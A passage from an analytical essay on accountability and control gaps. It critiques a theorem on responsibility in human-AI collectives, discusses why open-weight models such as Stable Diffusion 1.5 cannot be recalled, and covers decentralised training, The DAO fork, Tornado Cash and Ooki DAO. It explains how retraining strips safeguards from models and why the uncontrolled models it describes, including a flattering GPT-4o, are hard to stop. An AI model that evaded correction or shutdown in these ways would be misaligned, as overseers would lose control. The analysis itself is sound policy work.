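Stopping such a failure still leaves the question of who should answer for it, which is a version of the problem of many hands. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that the question sometimes has no acceptable answer. Their Accountability Incompleteness Theorem concerns "human-agent collectives", groups of people and AI agents whose actions influence one another and jointly produce outcomes. It sets four conditions, or axioms, for dividing responsibility among the members:

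1. Nobody bears responsibility for an outcome they did nothing to cause.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
3. At least one member bears more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only if influence runs in a loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In the antibiotic example, the manager's target affects the purchasing agent, whose orders affect the pricing agent, whose prices affect the manager. If people only review an agent's output and the agent never reacts to them, there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can then always be divided, however autonomous the agent is.

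With a loop, the answer depends on how autonomous the agents are. The paper multiplies two measures, each between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent does things outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second is how much of what the agent believes the supervisor cannot know. The lowest product among the AI agents in such loops is the group's score, written Λ. No division of responsibility can meet all four axioms if

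Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

where C_min is the smallest loop containing both people and AI agents, and |C_min| is the number of members in it, counting both. For a loop of one person and one agent, the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. For a loop of three, it is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Larger loops have higher thresholds because more members can share the responsibility.

The proof starts from an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect. By the first axiom, only they can be responsible for it. To foresee it, each member would have to predict an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. The paper argues that this limits each member's foresight to at most 1 − Λ, and the second axiom then limits each member's share of responsibility to the same amount. Together, the members can bear at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). If that is less than 1, their shares fall short of the 100% that the fourth axiom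 requires. The contradiction does not depend on the third axiom.

Suppose Λ is 0.7 for the three members of the antibiotic loop. Each can bear at most 30%, so together they can bear 90%, and nobody bears the remaining 10%. If Λ were 0.6, each could bear up to 40%, and their combined limit of 120% would be more than enough to cover the whole.

### How much the theorem proves

The second axiom is the weakest part. A drunk driver may have less than a 1% chance of killing someone on a particular trip, but if the driver does kill someone, few people would limit the driver's responsibility to 1%. Courts generally ask whether a kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable and don't cap a person's share of responsibility at the probability of the harm. Applied strictly, the axiom leaves most of the responsibility for any unlikely accident with nobody, even if one person caused it and no AI was involved.

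This also undermines the paper's claim that responsibility can always be divided below the threshold. The argument works only if the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga take this condition from a legal test for causation, but a test of who caused something doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted it.

The limit on foresight seems doubtful too. People can often predict an outcome without understanding the agent that helps produce it. If rumours of a shortage usually lead to a buying spree, a pharmacy manager can foresee the next one without knowing how the purchasing agent reasons. The proof would need a further assumption to rule such cases out.

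Even if the proof holds, the threshold is high. For a loop of three, the product of the two measures must exceed 0.67, so each measure must too. By the paper's definition, more than two-thirds of the agent's actions would then fall outside what its supervisor would approve. Few hospitals would keep using such a purchasing agent. The paper's hospital example scores only 0.175, and its trading firm example scores 0.621, just below the threshold. Both scores come from figures that Tibebu and Shemtaga chose for illustration.

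The theorem also assumes that the effects of each loop die down until the group settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that it does not cover systems without this property. It probably does not cover the flash crash, at least for the minutes when more trading led to more selling.

They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found unallocated responsibility in every group above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculated the unallocated amount with the theorem's own formula, so the test could hardly have produced any other result. They acknowledge that the experiments check only whether the model is consistent, and say the most useful next step is to measure autonomy in real systems.

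They have better answers to some other objections. If people accept that some responsibility will go unassigned, the threshold rises but doesn't disappear. For a loop of three in which only 80% has to be assigned, it rises to about 0.73. More transparency helps only by making agents more predictable, which lowers Λ. Judging the members by what they could have foreseen together also raises the threshold without removing it. The authors accept that the problem disappears if a group can be responsible as a whole, as in some Confucian and African ethical traditions. They plan to develop a version for groups.

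But the theorem concerns only how to divide responsibility, so even a perfect proof would not show that nobody can stop the system. The paper overstates this result when it calls groups above the threshold "ungovernable". The Chicago exchange paused the E-Mini without assigning blame, and a medicine marketplace could pause its orders whether Λ was 0.1 or 0.9.

### Making one party pay for everyone

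When several parties cause a harm that nobody can divide among them, courts can already compensate the victim through joint and several liability. The victim can collect the full amount from any one party, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. The EU's product liability rules work this way, as in the example of the Rotterdam ambulance.

Joint liability breaks the second axiom, because a company that had only a 30% chance of foreseeing the harm may have to pay for all of it. It also breaks the fourth if each party's liability counts as its share, since three parties that are each liable for everything have shares that add up to 300%. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability as evidence that the law does not allow any harm to go unassigned, and as a precedent for the shared responsibility they think necessary above the threshold. They say their theorem rules out only systems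 that divide responsibility among individuals. That is a fair reply, but it means the law has long had at least a partial answer to the problem they describe.

Joint liability works best with a few known parties that can pay. It would have been a poor way to deal with the flash crash because there were so many traders. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on trading in the E-Mini, counts 15,422 of them in the main contract that day. Making one of them pay for everyone's losses would have been arbitrary, and the richest would have been the most likely target. Companies might also keep their agents out of useful markets if a stranger's agent could cost them that much.

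When agents share a venue, its rules can settle in advance who pays for losses. A medicine marketplace could require every member to pay into a compensation fund, and use it to repay hospitals for orders that went wrong, no matter whose agent was at fault. Members could then predict their costs, and hospitals would not have to prove who foresaw what. No such agreement covers agents that meet on the open internet, so a victim there would still have to find someone to sue.

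## Models that cannot be recalled: open weights and training by a network

The Chicago exchange could pause the E-Mini because every trade went through its computers. A company that hosts its own AI model can similarly pause it, since every request goes through the company's servers. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't stop it. The developer can delete its own copy or publish a better version, but copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

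### What a developer gives up

Suppose a university lab publishes the weights of a model that answers pharmacists' questions about medicines. Two thousand people download it on the first day, and the lab doesn't know who most of them are. Within a month, a pharmacy chain has trained the model further on its own records, a hobbyist has compressed it to fit on a laptop, and somebody else has merged it with another model. People who download one of these variants may never have heard of the lab.

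The lab then finds that the model recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug for children. It would have found this sooner if it had hosted the model, because it could have read the conversations. It retrains the model and publishes a corrected version beside the faulty one. Pharmacists who hear about the correction can switch, but the lab has no list of users to notify, and nobody can list the children who may have received the wrong dose. Each variant also keeps the fault until its maker redoes their changes on the corrected version.

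The lab also loses control of the model's safeguards. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and answers on its own servers and close the accounts of people who misuse it. A lab can publish a filter along with the weights, but users can leave it off. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, but further training can weaken them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that even harmless further training can have this effect. The pharmacy chain might therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

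In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which corrected the model for everyone who used it through OpenAI. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could only have published a replacement and asked people to use it.

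Some developers have tried to require updates by contract. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". It also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse remotely and update the model electronically. But the licence irrevocably lets everyone copy and share the model, and a file on someone's laptop has no connection to the licensor. The licensor therefore has correction authority without correction capacity.

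The RAIL Initiative, which promotes licences of this kind, explains that the update clause was meant for critical failures. Users objected that it could force them to pay for every new version, even a worse one, and a later version of the licence dropped the requirement.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes images from written descriptions. Runway, a New York company, published it in October 2022 on the platform Hugging Face. Runway had developed it with the CompVis research group at a Munich university, using computing power from the company Stability AI.

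Stability AI almost immediately asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, flagged the dispute publicly in *Legal issue(s)* while the platform waited for a formal legal request. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request. A takedown at that point might still have kept the number of copies small, but the companies were arguing about ownership, and nobody had yet documented the harm the model would do.

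In June 2023 the child safety organisation Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that offenders were using the model to make sexual abuse images of children. That December the observatory compared the model's training data with databases of known abuse images and traced part of the fault to that data (*Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) reported more than 3,200 suspected images in an index of about 5.8 billion.

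LAION, the non-profit that maintained the index, took it offline immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later. The cleaned version helps developers of future models, but it doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on the old data. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero that nobody could take the old model back, because many people already had it on their own computers.

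Newer releases of Stable Diffusion made it much harder to create harmful images, but the old version remained the most popular for explicit images. Publishing a corrected model works best when users want the correction, as a pharmacist would want the right doses. It does least to prevent the most harmful uses of the old model, because offenders want the version with the fault.

Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page on 29 August 2024, 22 months after publishing it. A few days earlier, researcher David Evan Harris had asked the company why the model was still available, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained.

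| What Runway's removal might have reached | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Runway's page on Hugging Face | Runway removed the model |
| Other pages on Hugging Face | Volunteers put up copies; the maker of one last updated it nine days after the removal |
| Other platforms, such as GitHub and Civitai | Thorn found no similar removal |
| Variants that other people had trained | They kept working and stayed in circulation |
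| Copies on private machines | They kept working |

One copy is on Comfy-Org's archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which describes the file as identical to Runway's original and gives ordinary reasons for keeping it, such as testing old software. Another copy on Hugging Face is listed with the figure 2.36 million, apparently its download count. Most people who downloaded it probably had no bad purpose, because a lot of software was built around this model. When one user complained on a forum that Runway's page had vanished, someone pointed them to a copy with the same content (aki0327, in *\[License Agreement Error\] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*).

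Modified versions of an open-weight model probably matter more than exact copies of it. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that offenders mostly used versions that hobbyists and informal groups had trained further on adult material. Thorn concludes that proper data cleaning by the original developers would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had been equally careful. It still considers clean data essential, partly because training on abuse images exploits the children in them again.

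Runway's removal came very late, but a much faster one also failed. Microsoft released a text-to-speech model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code soon after, when it found people using the model in ways it hadn't intended (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). A notice on PyPI (2025), a site that distributes software, dates the first deletions to 4 September, ten days after the release. The person who wrote the notice had copied the code about two days earlier and had also backed up the models.

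### Who can still act after a release

When a developer loses control of a model, others still have some power over it, because most people get models from a few large sites and use them through products that some company maintains.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Remove a model and its known variants, and refuse new uploads of them | Other sites and private machines |
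| Payment company | Refuse to serve a site until the site changes its rules | Sites that don't need its services |
| Cloud company | Close the account of a customer who misuses the model | Machines that it doesn't own |
| App store | Remove an app built on the model | Websites, and software from other sources |
| Deployer | Correct or replace the model in its own product | Other people's products |

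Only the deployer can fully repair the system, because it controls the copy that its customers use. The others can make a model harder to find or use, which is worth doing because many people won't search obscure sites for a file. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the old Stable Diffusion so that it would remain only in the darkest corners of the internet.

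For that to work, the platforms have to act together. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Platforms already share digital fingerprints of known abuse images so that each can block what another has found. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested in 2023 that they do the same for models. This would catch exact copies, but a simple fingerprint changes whenever somebody converts or retrains the file. Casper and colleagues describe newer methods that compare the weights themselves to tell whether one model descends from another. Comparing two models takes little computation, but tracing descent across a whole platform would take millions of comparisons,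 and the methods still work poorly on models that combine several parent models.

### Safeguards that survive modification

If nobody can recall a model, its developer has to build in all of its protections before publishing it. Casper and colleagues review the research on this and identify 16 open problems. Three concern choosing training data, three concern training models to resist later tampering, four concern testing how a model behaves after tampering, and six concern releasing a model in stages and tracing it afterwards.

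The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a model that never learned something has nothing for a user to uncover. Several experiments have found that this makes models considerably harder to turn to harmful uses, and one research team's filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training did. But an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general habits such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. It is also unclear how well filtering can work in fields such as computer security, where the same knowledge is used for both attack and defence.

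Even if filtering removes everything about a dangerous subject from a model's training data, the model may still be able to answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or connects the model to a search engine. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard against this that also survives tampering.

Methods that try to remove knowledge after training have done worse. Developers often report that these methods withstand heavy retraining, but other researchers have generally undone them with much less retraining. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general abilities. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering harder. They aren't sure developers can make it hard enough to matter.

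Developers have published little about any of this. In October 2025 Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of that year's most downloaded open-weight models, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happened when the model was deliberately retrained to be harmful, and no developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they wrote down, and newer releases may be better. But a hospital choosing among the ten could not have learned from the documentation how well most of them would keep their safeguards.

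### Training by a network

Stable Diffusion 1.5 at least had known developers, who could have delayed its release. Governments have tended to assume that they could find anyone training a powerful model, because training takes many processors in one place. Hu and Rong give two examples of models that people trained together on machines far apart.

The first is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. Its training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and machines can do it with little communication between them, so anyone with suitable processors could join without permission. Participants' machines produced attempts, the training system used them to adjust the weights, and participants received the new weights for the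 next round.

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, was harder to train because the participants did the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. They had no reason to trust one another and worked over the ordinary internet. In this kind of training, each participant trains the model on some of the text and shares the resulting changes to the weights. The group needs a way to reject bad contributions and combine the rest, so that everyone continues from the same model.

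Both runs therefore needed organisers to choose the training material, write the software and set the rules for accepting work. An organiser who stopped combining the contributions could probably have halted either run, at least until the participants agreed on a replacement.

In 2024 the researcher Alexander Long warned of what he called the "No-Off Problem", in which no single party can halt a model that many people train together. Suppose a hundred participants in twenty countries contribute equally, and the rules for combining their work run automatically on a blockchain. If a court orders ten of them to stop, the other ninety carry on a little more slowly. To end the run, authorities would have to stop most participants or make taking part unprofitable.

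Stopping the training is a separate problem from recalling the model, and a developer can keep one power while giving up the other.

| How people train and release the model | Can one party stop the training? | Can one party recall the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains it and keeps the weights | Yes | Yes |
| A company trains it and publishes the weights | Yes | No |
| A network trains it under an organiser and publishes the weights | Probably | No |
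| A network with no organiser trains it, and each member holds a full copy | No | No |

If the members of a network need the current weights to do their work, stopping a training run at 80% still leaves them with the model as it stood at that point, which may be quite useful. A network could avoid this by giving each member only a fragment of the weights, so that the model would stop working if enough members left. But then no one could run the model alone, and being able to do so is a large part of the appeal of open weights.

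For now, recalling released models is a more pressing problem than training by a network. Identifiable companies train nearly all the capable open-weight models. A government could order them to stop, but it couldn't retrieve the models they have already published.

### The argument over openness

The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. A developer that holds a model back can still publish it later, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous the model is.

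This reason for withholding weights is weaker if similar weights are already public, because holding back one more model then achieves little. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed ones. They cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. A delay of that length could give software companies time to fix the flaws that a new model can find, though it won't keep an ability out of circulation for good.

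Supporters of openness can also argue that it increases the capacity to correct models by giving users the means to do it. A hospital that depends on a hosted model has to accept the vendor's changes, including bad ones, and may lose the model if the vendor retires it. With its own copy, the hospital can keep the version it has tested, examine its faults and retrain it, if it can afford the engineers to do so. In July, Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its servers because the commercial models refused to help.

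Open weights also let outsiders find faults that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. Casper and colleagues point to independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that was close to the best of its time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open models with greater transparency, wider testing and less market concentration. Similarly, LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, published the image index because he didn't want a handful of powerful companies to control the future of AI. The index's openness let Stanford's researchers find the abuse images, but it also let others train models on them.

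Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks agents that no human controls are inevitable and that banning open-source AI wouldn't prevent them. So, he argues, people should plausibly want more open-weight models to defend themselves with. That may be right for a company with a capable security team. But open weights could also make such agents arrive sooner and in greater numbers, which matters even if they are inevitable.

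Much of the disagreement depends on who is harmed by the fault. If it harms a hospital's own patients, the hospital has a strong reason to correct its copy of the model, and open weights help it do so. If a stranger uses a model to alter pictures of children, the person with the power to correct that copy is the one abusing it. Neither the children nor the developer can change it.

Some proposals would keep part of the benefit of openness without giving up control all at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on a rigorous assessment of the risks. Casper and colleagues discuss releasing a model in stages, for example by letting users run most of it themselves while the developer keeps a small part on its own server. The developer could withdraw that part if something went wrong. Splitting the model this way makes it slower, though, and researchers don't yet know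 how easily users could reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

A trial with a limited group would have let Microsoft withdraw its speech model before strangers had copies. But the trial might not have revealed the misuse, because people who plan to misuse a model are unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial.

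## Software built to have no controller: The DAO, Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO

Nobody can recall a published AI model, because each copy works without the others. A program on a blockchain also exists in thousands of copies, but the computers that hold them have to agree on what it does. No one running a single computer can change the program, but a large enough group can change it for everyone who stays with the group. Users of the Ethereum blockchain did this in 2016 to reverse a theft that no single company or court could have reversed. The makers of Tornado Cash and Ooki DAO later gave up control of their software too, as some makers of AI agents now do on the same networks. The authorities then had to find out what they could still do about the two projects.

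### How a program runs on a blockchain

About 7,500 computers, called nodes, jointly keep Ethereum's ledger of transactions, or blockchain (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York). To pay someone in ether, Ethereum's currency, a user sends the network a signed request and offers a fee. A specialist called a builder usually gathers these requests into a block, and a randomly chosen participant called a proposer adds the block to the chain. Other participants check that the block follows the rules, such as the ban on spending the same ether twice. In 2016, participants called miners did this work, competing to add blocks by performing huge numbers of calculations.

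A smart contract on the blockchain can hold money, and it runs whenever someone sends it a request and pays the fee. Some person or group can still alter a mutable contract, but nobody can alter an immutable one. A maker who makes a mutable contract immutable can't undo that choice.

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that manages money or software through smart contracts. Members usually vote with tokens, and the contracts carry out the result. The group needs no directors, office or bank account. Its members control only what their votes can change, which ranges from very little to everything, depending on the DAO.

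### The theft from The DAO

The best-known early example was The DAO, an investment fund. In spring 2016, about 11,000 people put in 12.7 million ether, then worth about $150 million. That was 14% of all the ether in existence, according to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*.

The contract had a fault: when investors withdrew their money, it paid them before reducing their balances. Suppose an investor with 100 ether withdrew it using a program that asked again the moment the money arrived. The balance still stood at 100, so the contract paid another 100, and the program asked again. On 17 June someone used this fault to take 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million. Anyone could watch the theft on the public ledger, but the contract had no built-in way for anyone to stop it.

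The stolen ether had gone into a linked contract, and The DAO's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing it until 27 July (Cryptonewz, 2016). This gave investors some time, and people proposed four ways to use it.

- **Take the money back.** A group of volunteers who called themselves Robin Hood used the same fault to remove ether before other thieves could, according to Fortune (2016). This protected most of what was left in the fund but did not recover what the thief already had.
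- **Freeze it.** In a "soft fork", miners would have refused any transaction that moved the stolen ether. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, put this option to Ethereum's users a week after the theft. Developers dropped it when researchers found that attackers could exploit the new rule to clog the network at almost no cost.
- **Return it.** In a "hard fork", users would install software with new rules, under which the ether moved to a contract that paid investors back. Computers with the old software would no longer agree with them about who owned what.
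- **Do nothing**, and let the thief keep the ether.

### Who had to agree to the hard fork

The fork required developers to write new software, miners to run it, and exchanges and other businesses to treat the resulting chain as the real one. None of these groups could compel the others. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network, that the decision could not be made by the foundation "or any other single entity". The foundation still had influence. Fortune reported that Ethereum's developers lobbied for the fork, and most users were accustomed to installing the software those developers recommended.

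In an online poll weighted by how much ether each voter held, 87% of the vote favoured the fork, according to Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*. The voters together held only about 5% of all ether.

The fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000 and moved about 12 million ether, from both the thief and the volunteers, into the recovery contract. Buterin (2016) announced that day in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners had joined and that investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether. The Ethereum Foundation's technical specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, lists this transfer as the fork's only change. The fork therefore repaired the loss without correcting the faulty program or reversing other people's transactions.

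A minority kept running the old software. On their chain, now called Ethereum Classic, the thief kept the ether. Anyone who held ether before the split now had the same amount on each chain. Six days after the split, Buterin (2016) wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the foundation would put its resources into the new chain but had never opposed others.

### Was the fork justified?

Supporters could point to a clear theft with identifiable victims and a remedy that took nothing from anyone else. Without the remedy, one unknown person would have owned about 4% of all ether. The majority also didn't force anyone to join, since the dissenters still have their chain.

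Opponents thought the fork broke the promise that had attracted people to Ethereum, which was that contracts would run as written no matter who objected. The withdrawals were valid under The DAO's code. If users could set aside a valid result because they disliked it, they might do so again for a worse reason, or because a government told them to.

The result was good, because investors who had lost their money to a programming error got it back within weeks. But the procedure was poor, because turnout was tiny, the rich had more votes, and many voters stood to recover their own money. Users could stay on the old chain, but a currency is useful mainly because other people accept it, so those who preferred the old chain still suffered when most businesses left.

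### How Tornado Cash gave up its off switch

Every payment on Ethereum is public, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can see what that person receives and spends. Tornado Cash, which three developers launched in 2019, makes payments harder to trace. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 100 ether, into a pool, gets a secret password, and later uses the password to withdraw the same sum to a new address. The link between the two addresses is obvious if nobody else has used the pool, but if a thousand people have each made a deposit, an observer has one chance in a thousand of guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from.

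Many people have lawful reasons to want private transactions. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court ruling, describes a user who donated to Ukraine's war effort through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. Thieves also used it, including North Korea's Lazarus Group, which put more than $455 million through it after a single theft.

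At first Tornado Cash's developers could update the pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public "ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least twenty contracts immutable. They then set up a DAO, but its members could vote only on new projects and optional features. Brownworth and colleagues describe an attack in May 2023 in which someone seized full control of the DAO's votes. The token's price dropped 40% before the attacker returned control. Even with every vote, the attacker could not have changed or closed the pools.

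### Sanctions on a program

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), accuses the service of repeatedly failing to put effective controls in place. It adds that the Treasury imposes sanctions to improve their targets' behaviour, not to punish them. A bank on the list can hire compliance staff and apply to be removed, but nobody could change how the Tornado Cash pools behaved.

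The sanctions instead affected the people around the pools. The main websites most users went through to reach Tornado Cash went offline, and some exchanges blocked payments connected with it. Brownworth and colleagues found that weekly transactions were 72% lower on average from the announcement until the end of 2023, and that deposits fell from about 1,184 a week to 307. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) also found a sharp and lasting fall across three blockchains combined.

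Use of Tornado Cash fell more than its usefulness to determined users. After an initial rush to withdraw, the amount of ether in every pool except the largest rose above its earlier level. Money launderers who stayed could therefore still hide their deposits among others, although Brownworth and colleagues note that fewer people were making deposits, which made this less effective.

Some of the companies that build blocks also left out Tornado Cash transactions. More did so after August 2023, when a lower court upheld the sanctions and removed some doubt about what the law required, but others kept including them. The two largest proposers, which together added about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). After that August, nearly all of these blocks came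 from a single builder. They earned proposers 15–23% less in fees than other blocks, so the proposers apparently acted on principle rather than for money.

### Why the appeals court ruled against the Treasury

Six users sued, and in November 2024 the appeals court agreed with them. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. The immutable pools weren't property, because nobody can keep anyone out of them. Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers they were meant to stop could still withdraw their money.

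The ruling did not cover mutable contracts, whose makers can disconnect them. It also left open whether the Treasury could have sanctioned Tornado Cash as an organisation, as the law firm Paul Hastings points out in *A Whirlwind of Change*. Willett suggested that Congress might want to update the 1977 law.

The court was probably right about what "property" means, but its ruling rewards developers for the choice that makes software hardest to correct. As the law stands, the Treasury can sanction a contract that its developers can still fix, but may be unable to sanction one they have given up the power to fix. The EU's product liability rules create a similar incentive because they are more lenient toward manufacturers that can no longer update their software.

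The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, though one of its developers, Roman Semenov, stayed on it (DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*). The following month a district judge barred the Treasury from enforcing the original sanctions.

Use has since recovered, though estimates differ on how far. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, finds more money in the pools than ever but about a third fewer depositors. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* puts Tornado Cash's share of all such "mixing" at 59% just before the sanctions, about 16% after them and more than 40% by late 2025. Researchers at Cambridge put its 2025 share at about 25%, presumably because they count differently, and find that a rival called Railgun, which checks deposits against lists of suspect addresses, now handles 71%. They also conclude that the sanctions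 drove away ordinary people more effectively than criminals (NewsBTC's *Crypto mixing is back and criminals adapted faster than the rules did*). On 23 July 2026 a thief sent $44 million through Tornado Cash in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*.

| Measure | Did it change the pools? | Whom it reached | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
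| Sanctions, August 2022 | No | American users, exchanges and some block builders | A large fall that lasted while they were in force |
| Loss of the main websites | No | People who couldn't use the contracts directly | Probably a large part of that fall |
| Arrests and convictions | No | The developers | Hard to separate, because Dutch police made the first arrest in the same week as the sanctions |
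| Appeals court ruling and delisting, 2024–25 | No | The Treasury, and users who had stayed away | A substantial recovery |

### Punishing people who can no longer act

The man Dutch police arrested that week was Alexey Pertsev. In May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. He had told theft victims who asked for help that he could do nothing, and he argued in his defense that he couldn't prevent abuse because of how Tornado Cash worked. The judges held that if he had wanted the power to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in", according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*.

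Pertsev has appealed and hopes for a hearing in 2027. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, asks whether someone who can't change a program should be held responsible forever for what other people do with it (DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*). This is a fair objection to open-ended liability, but it only partly fits Pertsev's case. The court found that he kept developing Tornado Cash until his arrest, knowing that criminals were using it, and that each new step hid their money better. He could have stopped developing it, even though he couldn't close the pools.

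American prosecutors make a similar argument about Roman Storm, another of the founders. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run a money transmitting business that moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds (U.S. Department of Justice's *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*). The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, money laundering and evading sanctions. Storm asked the judge to acquit him, and at a hearing in April 2026 she asked the prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said it was not, but suggested that maintaining it could be, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

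After the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would bring no new cases over truly decentralised software, but its New York office still wants to retry Storm on the remaining charges. In August 2026, with Storm's request for acquittal still undecided, the judge moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 (The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026)).

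None of this could alter the pools, but the prosecutions may still influence whether future developers keep a way to intervene in their software. The Dutch judgment gives them a reason to keep one, while the American ruling on sanctions gives them a reason not to.

### Ooki DAO and the chat box

The American company bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it handed control of the software to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. One founder had told members that when regulators asked the company to comply, it would be unable to do anything because it would have given everything to the community.

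The CFTC, the futures regulator, held that a business like this had to register with it. In September 2022 it settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. A lawsuit can't proceed until the defendant has received the papers, and Ooki DAO had no office or officers to receive them. So the CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum.

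Several cryptocurrency groups objected that a DAO was a technology, not a person, and that the CFTC should find and sue individual members. Judge William Orrick disagreed that December. California law recognises unincorporated associations, such as clubs and churches that have not registered as companies. A group counts as one if its members share a purpose and act under a common name, and if fairness requires a court to treat it as a legal entity. Orrick found that Ooki DAO's voting members met these conditions and that the group knew about the lawsuit. As a precaution, he also had the CFTC serve the two founders, who held tokens.

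Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to take down its website. The order also applied to any company that hosted the site or registered its domain name, so those companies could take the site down even if the DAO ignored the order.

The judgment did not delete any smart contracts, so it could make the software harder to find but couldn't by itself turn it off. Unlike Tornado Cash, though, Ooki DAO had members whose votes controlled the software, so a majority could have changed it to obey the law. In Hu and Rong's terms, the court dealt with an accountability gap by naming the group as the responsible party. There was no complete incapacitation gap, despite the founder's hopes, because the group still had the power to act.

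One of the CFTC's own commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that holding voters responsible would discourage people from taking part in governance. If voting makes a member liable, someone who votes for a safety fix takes a risk that a member who ignores the problem avoids. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego added to that worry by allowing victims of a $55 million theft from the same software to pursue token holders as partners in a business, who can each be liable for its debts.

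### When a coalition can act

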